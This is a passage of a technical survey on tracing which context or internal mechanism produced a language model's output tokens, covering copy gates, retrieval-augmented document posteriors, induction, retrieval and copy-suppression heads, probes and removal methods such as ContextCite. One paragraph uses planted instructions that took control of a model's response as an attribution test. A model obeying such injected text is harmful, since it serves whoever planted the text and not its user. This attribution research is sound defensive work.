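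Godey and Artzi examined where the copy branch helps by sorting held-out tokens by c, the probability of the copy token, and comparing each Copy-Paste model with its ordinary counterpart on the same tokens. The Copy-Paste models had a lower loss at every level of c and for every backbone. When c was near zero, the improvement must have come from the better-trained backbone. The improvement mostly grew as c rose, which is good evidence that the gate identifies tokens for which a pointer is useful.

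At intermediate copy probabilities, the full-attention and hybrid Copy-Paste models chose the correct token no more often than ordinary models did. Their loss was lower because they assigned higher probability to the correct tokens, but a model without a pointer would usually have picked the same ones. A moderate copy probability is therefore weak evidence that the output depended on the copy branch. These comparisons also use c, which overstates copying because it ignores the sink.

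The gate rises over a long document as the sink's share falls, and two measurements suggest that this reflects real copying more than accidental matches. On 5,000 documents of 16,000 tokens, the average distance to the copied position grew almost in proportion to the model's position in the document, and by the end the sliding-window model was copying from more than 2,000 tokens back. The Copy-Paste models' predictions also kept improving, with perplexity falling to between 6.5 and 7 by the end of the documents. The ordinary sliding-window and hybrid models levelled off at between 10 and 13, and the ordinary full-attention model broke down past its training length. Accidental matches would probably not improve predictions this much, though they could still account for some of the gate's rise.

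Copying may also help most where parametric knowledge is weak. Godey and Artzi tested a small model, trained only on English, on text in other languages. The copy branch lowered perplexity by about 2% on English, 14% on Arabic and 22% on Mandarin Chinese. They suggest that copying matters more when the model can't predict the next token from what it has learned. A gate used for attribution should rise in those cases, but they report only perplexity for this test, not whether the gate rose.

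### Weights over documents

Some systems mix documents rather than branches. In the paper that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, describe a model called RAG-Token. A retriever searches 21 million short passages from Wikipedia and gives each of the best few a weight π_k. A generator called BART then predicts the next token once for each passage, reading the question and that passage alone. The final probability is

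P(w) = Σ π_k · P_k(w)

where P_k(w) is the probability of w after reading passage k. Once the model has produced w, Bayes' rule gives the share that each passage supplied:

r_k = π_k · P_k(w) / P(w)

Lewis and colleagues call this the document posterior. It is calculated in the same way as the responsibility of a copy branch, with passages in place of branches. *CONCORD* (2026) applies a mixture of this form to documents that have to stay on separate machines, and lets the weights change at every token.

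The retriever's weights in RAG-Token depend only on the question, so the posterior over passages changes from token to token only because the generator's predictions differ between passages. Suppose there are five passages with a weight of 0.2 each. If the generator gives the next word a probability of 0.6 with one passage and 0.05 with each of the others, the posterior for that one passage is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. If the following word has a probability of 0.98 with all five, the posterior for every passage returns to 0.2.

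Lewis and colleagues show this with an example in which they asked the model to write a *Jeopardy!*-style clue whose answer was "Hemingway". Its clue mentioned both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. The posterior was high for a passage about the first novel at the word "Sun", and highest for a passage about the second novel when that title began. It flattened after the first token of each title. Lewis and colleagues infer that the generator needed a document to choose the book but could finish the title from its own parameters.

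A flat posterior doesn't prove this, because the posterior would also be flat if every passage contained the title and so predicted the word about equally well. Lewis and colleagues therefore gave the beginning of the clue to a version of BART that had no documents. Starting from "The Sun", it completed the title correctly, so the title was stored in its parameters. But it then named "The Sun Also Rises" again instead of a second novel. It produced *A Farewell to Arms* only when the researchers also supplied the "A" that begins that title. In this example the documents seem to have determined which books were named, and parametric knowledge seems to have completed their titles. This is a single example, and the BART model in the test was trained separately from the one inside RAG-Token. But few other studies check a token-level weight against what a model can do without its sources.

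A system that carries its weights forward would give a different posterior. *BERAG* (2026), a method for answering questions about images, updates each document's weight by Bayes' rule after every token and uses the result for the next token. With the numbers above, the favoured passage would stay at 0.75 through the rest of the title, because a word that all passages predict equally well leaves the weights unchanged. If a second passage then gave the first word of another title a probability of 0.6 and the others gave it 0.05, the two passages would end up with about 0.44 each, whereas RAG-Token would give the second passage 0.75. The same predictions lead to different attributions because BERAG models the answer as coming from one unknown document, while RAG-Token allows a new document at each token.

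A document posterior also has no place for parametric knowledge, because its shares across the documents always add up to 1. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty document that could take some of the weight, as a sink does in a copy branch, but left it out because it did not improve performance. Yet their models often used parametric knowledge. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer to a question from one standard set, they were still right 11.8% of the time. The posterior would have assigned those answers entirely to the retrieved passages. In early experiments on story writing, the retriever learned to return the same passages whatever the input, and the generator learned to ignore them. The posterior would still have attributed the output to those passages, even though the generator was not using them.

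Lewis and colleagues got better evidence of dependence by changing the documents themselves. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one model who held each office, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% and 4%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so most of the correct names must have depended on the documents.

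## Copying that does not pass through the gate

Adding a copy branch to a transformer doesn't remove its existing ways of copying. An ordinary transformer has no pointer at its output, yet it can repeat a name that never occurred in its training data. It does this with attention heads, the separate attention computations that run in parallel in each layer. In each head, the match between a query and the keys determines which positions the head reads, and the value vectors at those positions determine what it adds to the vector at the current position.

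### A repeated name, step by step

Suppose a text reads "Zora Quill arrived. Zora", and each word is one token. The name is invented, so the model can only get "Quill" from the context. Two heads in different layers are enough:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at "Quill" attends to the word just before it. It adds the identity of that word to the vector at "Quill", which now holds the information that "Zora" came before.
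2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Zora" uses the current word as its query. The query matches the information stored in step 1, so the head attends to "Quill" and not to the first "Zora".
3. The value at that position carries the identity of "Quill" to the current position, where it raises the logit of "Quill". (A logit is the score that the output layer gives a token before the softmax.)

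*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes this mechanism in two-layer models, along with a variant that matches positions instead of words. In the variant, an early head records the position of the first "Zora" at the second "Zora", and the induction head uses that position to find the word that followed the first.

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced induction heads, which appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then defined them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. They argued that such heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict late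 tokens in a text better than early ones. Their evidence is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

None of these steps requires a copy branch. In a Copy-Paste model, the logit in step 3 belongs to the vocabulary distribution, so the model can output "Quill" even when the gate is 0. The Hindi-to-Hindi translation model presumably also used attention inside the network to reproduce most of its input while its gate stayed close to 0.

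### Copying a meaning instead of a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names. A model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to copy the word, a token-level head attends to "w", while a concept-level head attends to "wing", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token. They identified concept-level heads by their effect on the token after next. If a head raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w", it is probably copying the whole word.

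They then disabled each kind of head in Llama-2-7b by replacing its output with an average. Without the top token-level heads, the model could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate lists of words. Without the top concept-level heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. When they disabled 32 token-level heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, dropping the phrase "not without pleasure" and changing "in many cases" to "many times".

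The word "times" isn't in the original sentence, so a copy branch's responsibility for it would be 0, even though its meaning came from the context.

### Retrieval heads and copy suppression

An induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current word, but a model answering a question about a long document often has no such cue. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy in this situation. They were partly inspired by CopyNet, which they describe as a single attention head that copies from input to output. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park among up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. A head scored a hit whenever the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was writing. Its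 retrieval score is the number of distinct tokens hit, divided by the number in the hidden sentence. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored 0. The score alone doesn't prove that a head caused the output, so Wu and colleagues also disabled heads. Disabling the top 50, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. With its top heads disabled, one model invented an answer about visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference on questions that a model answered directly from its own knowledge. This contrast helps with attribution because it distinguishes heads that retrieve from the context from those that draw on parametric knowledge.

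Other heads work against copying. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 heads in seven classes, including some that copied names to the output and some that lowered the score of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the heads that lowered the score. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. A suppressing head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the effect of the head they studied.

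Copy suppression complicates experiments that disable heads. If a researcher disables the heads that copy a name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. In the task with Mary and John, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. A small drop in performance after disabling a copying head can therefore understate how much the model relied on it.

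Suppression could also affect the gate's evidence. If the backbone finds a name in the context and then suppresses it, P_vocab for that name will be low, just as if the backbone had never found it. The copy branch's responsibility would then rise even though the pointer had not changed.

### Copying in the late layers

In a September 2026 experiment, He, Liu and colleagues located copying within one model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B (*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*). They gave it short prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They used 100 names in five kinds of prompt.

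For the single-token names, the researchers let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network. Success peaked for windows near layer 20, fell near layer 24, and rose again towards the end. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. When they instead blocked access only within an 8-layer window, the same two regions mattered most. The layers that fetch the name in this model are thus close to the output, but they would still be inside the backbone of a gated model.

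He and colleagues also stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while the position where the model writes its answer could still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person but gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". Restoring the other words' attention to the name in only the fifth and sixth layers substantially improved exact copying in the two kinds of prompt where they tried it. When the answer position could attend to those words but not to the name itself, almost every answer was wrong, so the words generally didn't store the name. They seem mainly to guide later attention to it.

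The answer "George" shows that classifying a token as either copied or generated can be too simple. The model got the person from the context and the first name from training. A copy branch's responsibility for "George" would again be 0, but the model would probably not have written it without "Orwell" in the context. These results come from one model and very short prompts, so the layers involved may differ in other models or with longer prompts.

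### Replacing the value at the source

High attention to a word doesn't prove that a head carries the word's identity forward. Dahiya and Blondin tested this in *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026) while studying how Pythia models learn the task with Mary and John. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer "John", the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7%, while general next-word prediction kept improving.

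The researchers used one set of prompts to select heads that seemed to cause the error, and a different set to test them. They replaced the value vectors that these heads read at the first "John" with values from a prompt that had another name there. They left the text of the original prompt unchanged, including its second "John". If the heads had responded only to repetition, their output should not have followed the new name.

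It did follow the new name at the low point of all four training runs they tested. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the higher of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated name. The replacement raised this margin by 0.412 and 0.972 in two 160-million-parameter models, 0.596 at 410 million parameters and 0.212 at 1 billion. Every confidence interval was above zero. This is strong evidence that the heads were copying the name from that position, and better evidence than an attention map can give.

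Suppression developed later. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the head that eventually did most to suppress "John" had less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention at the low point, and 85% a thousand training steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's fully trained parameters into the early model and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the three official model sizes, the same operation closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logits between the early and final models.

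The backbone's bias toward repeated words can therefore change sharply without visibly affecting overall loss. Nobody has repeated this test on a model with a copy branch, but the result is a reason to recalibrate a gate after further training.

A similar replacement test shows that heads can copy without a matching cue. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the attention pattern fixed and swapped the value at one position. The output of selected heads moved towards the new word. When they removed the earlier cue that an induction head would match, copying weakened but did not disappear.

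Such copying can affect answers unrelated to the copied words. In one example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Part of the effect came from attention heads that promoted words from the irrelevant sentence while contributing less to the correct answer. A removal test would correctly show that the sentence influenced the logit of "Berlin", although it was not the source of the answer.

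### Why a low gate does not exclude copying

These mechanisms could produce the earlier "Tokyo" example in a real model. Attention heads in the backbone copy the word from the document and raise its logit, and the gate can then stay low because the pointer would add little.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *From Copying to Composition* that copying is too widely distributed for a handful of heads to account for it, so disabling the copying heads may not prevent this. Their prompts assigned invented endings to words, such as "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". One prompt showed that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um" and asked for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example favours "wug-or-um". Six of 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability.

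In several models, disabling the five heads that most strongly promoted the copied answer made that answer less likely, but the preference for it remained. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty that reduced ten such heads' attention to the copied ending almost to zero. The ending still influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. Wu and colleagues did impair retrieval by disabling about 50 heads, but those heads also help a model use its context when it reasons step by step.

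### The two routes trade off

A copy branch seems to take over some of the backbone's work. Godey and Artzi gave their 1.7-billion-parameter models a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gave on average more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence. With sequences of 128 tokens, counting both halves, the Copy-Paste backbones had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15, out of 768 heads in each model.

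The Copy-Paste models also copied better. With full attention, or a mixture of full-attention and sliding-window layers, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary models got worse as the distance to the first occurrence grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats per token on the repeated half, which is worse than the 10.8 it would have gotten by guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

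Godey and Artzi conclude that the pointer takes over copying that an ordinary model spreads across many heads. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't show how much each route contributes to copying any particular token. Random tokens have no meaning as a sequence, so the test also provides little evidence about heads that copy concepts or retrieve the answer to a question. A backbone could keep those heads even if it lost most of its induction heads.

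The backbones also kept some induction heads. Induction was usually concentrated in a single head with a high score, and one such head can be enough to repeat a name like "Quill".

### Hiding the documents from the backbone

A more reliable solution is to stop the backbone from reading the documents when it answers, as Godey and Artzi did in the test described earlier. They fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter models on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and added 5 to 50 irrelevant ones. The backbone encoded each document separately. When processing the question and answer, the model could access the documents only through the keys that the copy branch stored.

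With 500 irrelevant documents, these models still gave the exact answer to 34% to 38% of questions. The test used 200 questions, so the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, and small differences between models could be due to chance.

Ordinary models with access to the documents through only the last attention layer had twice as much stored information per token as the copy branch. They still answered only 14% of questions correctly, about the same as a model without access to the documents. That 14% roughly estimates the share of questions a model can answer from parametric knowledge or guessing, so the Copy-Paste models' extra 20 to 24 points with 500 irrelevant documents must come largely from the documents.

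The gate is more informative here because the vocabulary distribution for the first token of an answer can't depend on the documents. The probability of the copy token, c, can't depend on them either, since the same backbone state produces it. A high c shows only that the question looks like one to answer by copying. The documents do affect the position weights and the share s that goes to the sink, so the effective gate λ = c(1 − s) is more informative than c.

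A removal test also takes little compute with this design. The backbone encodes each document separately, so deleting one leaves the other documents' keys unchanged. Software only has to drop the deleted document's positions and rescale the remaining weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose c = 0.9, and the copy branch puts 0.7 of its weight on "Paris" in one document, 0.1 on other words in other documents, and 0.2 on the sink. Deleting that document leaves one third of the weight on the other words and two thirds on the sink. The effect on "Paris" depends on whether the model can produce the answer without it.

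| | Model does not know the answer | Model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| P_vocab("Paris") | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| P("Paris") with the document | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Responsibility of the copy branch | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| P("Paris") without the document | 0.07 | 0.67 |

In the first case, the copy branch has a high responsibility for the answer, and the answer's probability drops sharply when the document is removed. In the second, the copy branch supplies 70% of the probability of "Paris", but "Paris" would still be the most likely answer without the document. Hiding the documents accounts for copying inside the backbone, but it doesn't resolve attribution when two sources agree.

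It does help with the earlier case, in which a treaty in one passage led the pointer to the word "Paris" in another. If both passages are in the same document, the pointer's exact position may still mislead, but it identifies the right document. If they are in different documents, the first can't affect the keys of the second. However, a HotpotQA answer may need both relevant paragraphs to support it, and the pointer identifies only the one it copied the word from.

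After the first token, the documents can still influence the backbone through words the model has already copied, as in the earlier example of "Marie" and "Curie". If the copy branch takes "Orwell" from a document, an induction head can repeat the name two sentences later through the vocabulary branch, with a gate of 0. A copied date of 1887 can likewise lead the model to write "nineteenth century", even if no document contains that phrase.

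This leakage is an inference from the design, and Godey and Artzi did not measure it. It probably had little effect on the HotpotQA results, because most answers there are only a few words long. In a long answer, more and more of the text could depend on the documents while the gate stayed low. A developer could estimate the leakage by replacing a copied name with another and having the model regenerate the rest of the answer. Later words that consistently change with the name depend on it, even if the gate was low when the model wrote them.

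## Finding the source in a model that has no gate

Most deployed language models have no explicit copy gate, so researchers have no λ to read and have tried to find a token's source in other ways. Some researchers split the token's probability among the parts of the network, some train a classifier to recognize the source from the network's internal vectors, and some remove parts of the context and measure what changes. These methods measure different things, so they can attribute the same "Paris" to different sources even when each works as intended.

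### Splitting a token's probability

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Earlier research found that feed-forward layers store many learned facts, but this doesn't establish that they add only parametric knowledge or that attention adds only context.

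Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector on this idea. It looks for answers that contradict the retrieved passages or go beyond them, in cases where the passages are accurate and relevant. It uses two scores:

- **The context score** takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most, averages their last-layer vectors, and measures how similar the average is to the vector at the current position.
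- **The parametric score** measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the next-token distribution. To get the distributions before and after the layer, the method passes unfinished vectors straight to the output layer, a technique that researchers call the logit lens.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on unfaithful answers. When Sun and colleagues interfered with the heads and layers they had singled out, the model's loss changed more than when they interfered with others.

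They describe both scores as proxies, which seems right. A head that attends to "Paris" in a document gets a high context score when the model writes "Paris", even if the model recalled the word from training. The parametric score counts any change that a feed-forward layer makes, whatever information the layer used.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, replaced the proxies with a complete accounting of each token's probability. Let h_0 be the vector before the first layer, m_l the vector after attention in layer l, and h_l the vector after that layer's feed-forward part. Let Φ(h) be the probability that the output layer would give the token w if it read h directly. With L layers,

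P(w) = Φ(h_0) + Σ [Φ(m_l) − Φ(h_{l−1})] + Σ [Φ(h_l) − Φ(m_l)] + [P(w) − Φ(h_L)]

The two sums over the layers give the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layers. The last term is the contribution of the final normalization, which rescales the vector just before the output layer. Together, the terms form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels. Here is an example with invented numbers for a two-layer model that writes "Paris".

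| Point in the network | Probability of "Paris" | Change | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | Initial embedding |
| After attention in layer 1 | 0.02 | +0.02 | Attention |
| After the feed-forward part of layer 1 | 0.05 | +0.03 | Feed-forward |
| After attention in layer 2 | 0.55 | +0.50 | Attention |
| After the feed-forward part of layer 2 | 0.50 | −0.05 | Feed-forward |
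| After the final normalization | 0.90 | +0.40 | Normalization |

Attention gets 0.52, the feed-forward layers −0.02 and the normalization 0.40, which add up to 0.90.

TPA then divides the attention part in two steps. It first gives each head a share of the layer's change. If a head directly adds z to the token's logit, its share is exp z divided by the sum of exp z over all heads. TPA then splits each head's share according to its attention weights on four kinds of position: the question, the retrieved passages, the model's earlier output and the current token. Together with the embedding, the feed-forward layers and the normalization, this makes seven sources. Suppose layer 2 has two heads, which add 3 and 1 to the logit of "Paris". The stronger head gets 88% of the 0.50, or 0.44. If 70% of its attention is on the retrieved passages, they receive 0.31 from this head.

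### Why an exact sum is not a causal account

The changes would still total 0.90 if we replaced every intermediate probability in the table with a random number, so the exact sum is no evidence that the split is right. In a model with a gate, by contrast, the model itself adds the two terms of the mixture to produce the probability.

A causal claim would be about what happens when a component stops working. In the example, the feed-forward part of layer 1 gets credit for only 0.03, but attention in layer 2 may depend on its output to find the right word. Disabling the feed-forward part could then remove most of the 0.90.

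The rule for dividing credit among heads is also a choice. Lu and colleagues use exponentials because direct division becomes unstable when the heads' contributions nearly cancel. But an exponential is always positive, so a head that lowers the probability of "Paris" still gets a little credit when attention as a whole raises it. When attention as a whole lowers it, the head that favours "Paris" most gets the largest share of the loss.

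The seven sources also do not correspond neatly to context and parametric knowledge. A feed-forward layer operates on a vector to which attention has already added information from the document. Sun and colleagues describe a model's internal vectors as the result of querying parametric knowledge with the context. If a document gives a date of 1887 and a feed-forward layer turns it into "nineteenth century", TPA credits the feed-forward layer, although the phrase depends on the document. The opposite error can also occur. Earlier layers may have added stored facts about France to the vector at the word "France", and when attention later reads that vector, TPA credits the text containing the word.

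TPA detects unfaithful answers fairly well. Lu and colleagues average the seven shares separately for nouns, numbers and 16 other word classes, then train a classifier on the resulting 126 values. They report AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people checked against the retrieved passages, TPA scored 0.787 for Llama-2-7B, 0.868 for Llama-2-13B and 0.821 for Llama-3-8B. The best version of ReDeEP scored 0.746, 0.824 and 0.752.

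These scores don't validate the split, because the labels record whether the passages support an answer, not where the answer came from. The classifier also links a large normalization share on numbers to unfaithful answers in Llama-2-7B but to faithful ones in Llama-2-13B. This reversal between two sizes of the same model would be strange if the share measured a source. More likely, the classifier has learned which internal patterns accompany errors in each model.

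### Training a probe on answers with a known source

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. To train one to recognize sources, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink and colleagues created such answers for AttriWiki by making sure that only one source was available each time:

1. They take a Wikipedia passage, such as one about the Battle of Evesham, and a language model picks out names in it, such as King Henry III.
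2. They test whether the model under study can supply the name from memory. They use a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before it. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, they delete every mention of it from the passage, so a correct answer has to come from parametric knowledge. If the model doesn't know it, they leave it in and delete a different name, so that a deletion doesn't give away the label. A correct answer then has to come from the context.
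4. They add the start of a sentence that calls for the name, let the model finish it, and record the vectors from every layer.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe forms a weighted average of the vectors from all layers and applies logistic regression to it:

p = σ(w · Σ α_l h_l + b)

Here p is the probability that the answer came from parametric knowledge, and training sets w, b and the layer weights α_l. The researchers report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts both classes equally. At the first token of the answer, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92. At the last token of the name, it scored 0.94 to 0.96. A small neural network did slightly better, with a best score of 0.96.

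Some of the probe's success may come from the wording of the passages. Models tend to know famous facts but not obscure ones, so passages labeled "parametric" more often contained words like "countries", and those labeled "contextual" more often contained words like "towns". Classifiers given only the passage, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.65 to 0.67, which is better than guessing but far below the probe.

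The larger difficulty is that three things are true of every AttriWiki example labeled "contextual". The name is in the passage, the model can't produce it without the passage, and the model took it from the passage. A probe could score well by detecting any one of these. The researchers separated them with further tests, mostly on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Questions | Does the model know the answer? | Context | Result |
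|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | Assumed | No passage | 96% to over 99% classed as parametric |
| SQuAD | No | States the answer | 92% to over 99% classed as contextual |
| SQuAD with a random passage | Yes | Unrelated | 92% classed as parametric |
| SQuAD with a decoy | Yes | Contains the answer's words in an unrelated role | 72% classed as parametric |
| SQuAD with both sources | Yes | States the answer | 87.1% classed as contextual |

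The accuracies in the first two rows, from 0.92 to over 0.99, are the main evidence that the probe transfers to new data. They prove little on their own, because a classifier that only detected whether a passage was present would classify every question correctly. The third row rules out that explanation. The last row shows that the probe isn't simply detecting whether the model has learned the fact, since the model had learned all of these answers and the probe mostly classed them as contextual.

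The decoy test, in which the passage contains the right words but supposedly does not state the fact, is the most informative. The probe classed the answer as contextual in 28% of these cases. The small neural network, which scored best on AttriWiki, was 54% accurate here, little better than chance. Brink and colleagues did not check that every decoy passage was irrelevant, so the true error rate may be lower. Even so, the probe seems to respond partly to the presence of the answer in the context.

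This makes it hard to interpret the probe when both sources are available. Brink and colleagues conclude from the 87.1% that models overwhelmingly default to the context. They may be right, but they had no independent label for these answers, and the probe's training data contained no such cases. Some of the 87.1% could come from the same tendency that produced errors on the decoys, so we would need other evidence to know whether the probe classified these answers correctly.

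The probe's performance also depends on the topics it was trained on. On questions where a planted false statement conflicted with the model's knowledge, its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, higher than that of earlier probes trained on such conflicts. But it scored only 0.37 for Mistral-7B on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

Probes need little compute, however. Preparing the data for one model takes about 10 hours on a single GPU, and training the probe takes under a minute. After that, each answer requires only a small calculation on vectors that the model has already computed. But every new model, and often every update to a model, needs a new probe.

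### Removing the whole document

Removal methods compare what a model predicts with and without some of its context. An early example is Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They studied BART, a transformer without a pointer, after fine-tuning on news summaries. For each token of a summary, they compared the full model's next-token distribution with that of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was the same summarizer without the article, and the other was the original BART from before the fine-tuning. They measured the distance between two distributions p and q as

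D = Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common.

For 17.6% of tokens on XSum, both models without access to the article produced distributions within 0.5 of the full model's. These tokens were mostly function words and familiar continuations, such as "Nations" after "United". For 69.6% of tokens, both distances were above 0.5, so the prediction depended on the article. The pointer-generator trained on XSum had an average gate of only about 0.17. BART is a different and much stronger model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the suspicion that a low gate understates how much a summary depends on its article.

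The comparison can also reveal what a model memorized and when. One summary began "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". Without the article, the original BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, while the fine-tuned summarizer gave the same probability to the first piece of "Minogue". Xu and Durrett think those words alone don't justify such confidence in "Jenner", and they attribute such cases to memorized pretraining data.

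They caution that if a model gives the same prediction without the article, the words of the summary so far are sufficient to explain it, but the full model may still have used the article. For example, the model predicts "Khan" after "Sadiq" with or without an article about London's mayoral election, but when the article is present, an attention head could have copied the name from it.

### Removing sentences at random

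Removing the whole document shows whether it mattered but not which sentence did. The obvious next step is to remove one sentence at a time, but this requires a separate run for every sentence. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sentences at once and needs fewer runs:

1. It splits the context into sentences and keeps each one with probability 1/2. The list v records which sentences it kept, with 1 for kept and 0 for removed.
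2. It computes the probability f(v) that the model would give to its original response with only those sentences in the context. It does not generate a new response.
3. It repeats this n times, usually 32, and converts each probability into log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v)/(1 − f(v))].
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that remain.

The fit chooses one weight w_j per sentence and a constant b to minimize

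(1/2n) Σ_i [g(v_i) − b − w · v_i]² + α Σ_j |w_j|

The left part measures prediction error over the n random removals. The right part is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. A weight of 2 means keeping the sentence raises the log-odds of the response by 2.

If k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k log d. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. They add about 32 times the compute of generating the response. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response.

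To test the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the weights correctly ranked the effects of new random removals. On question answering and summarization, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat averaged attention, text similarity and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

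Planted instructions provide a test with a known answer. When a planted text controlled Llama-3-8B's response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source in 90 of 91 cases. On two sets of about 20 cases with a smaller model, it did so 90% and 85% of the time. One of the apparent failures was arguably correct. The model had refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire instead of to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text.

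These cases are favourable because a single sentence caused each response. ContextCite has trouble when sentences depend on one another. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," removing the middle sentence changes who "he" is. ContextCite also misses indirect influence. If a model takes a birth year from the document and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age may appear to have no source, because the year stays in the response when ContextCite removes the document. Leakage through earlier output can make a gate misleading in the same way.

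### Can attention weights replace removal?

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, so using them to find sources would take much less computation than repeated removal. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether these weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different attention patterns that led to equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to claim that any one of those patterns explains the prediction.

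Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the rest of the model. They could train recurrent networks to use the alternative attention patterns, but those patterns did badly in a simple diagnostic test. That alternatives exist therefore does not prove that the original pattern is uninformative. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the more practical objection that other methods exist specifically to find which input words mattered to a prediction, so there is no obvious reason to prefer attention for that goal.

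The dispute resembles the earlier problem with gates. Many values of λ fit the same output, but a trained network has less freedom than that suggests. Attention may likewise carry information about sources, and experiments are needed to show how much.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) turned this into a prediction task. Its method, AT2, starts from the fact that only some heads copy from the context, so averaging over all heads dilutes the useful ones. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, it listed all three distances. One head attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while others attended to words that seemed irrelevant.

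AT2 therefore learns one coefficient θ_h for each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. To train the coefficients, the researchers randomly remove sources and add up the scores of those that remain. They adjust θ so that these totals correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the original response.

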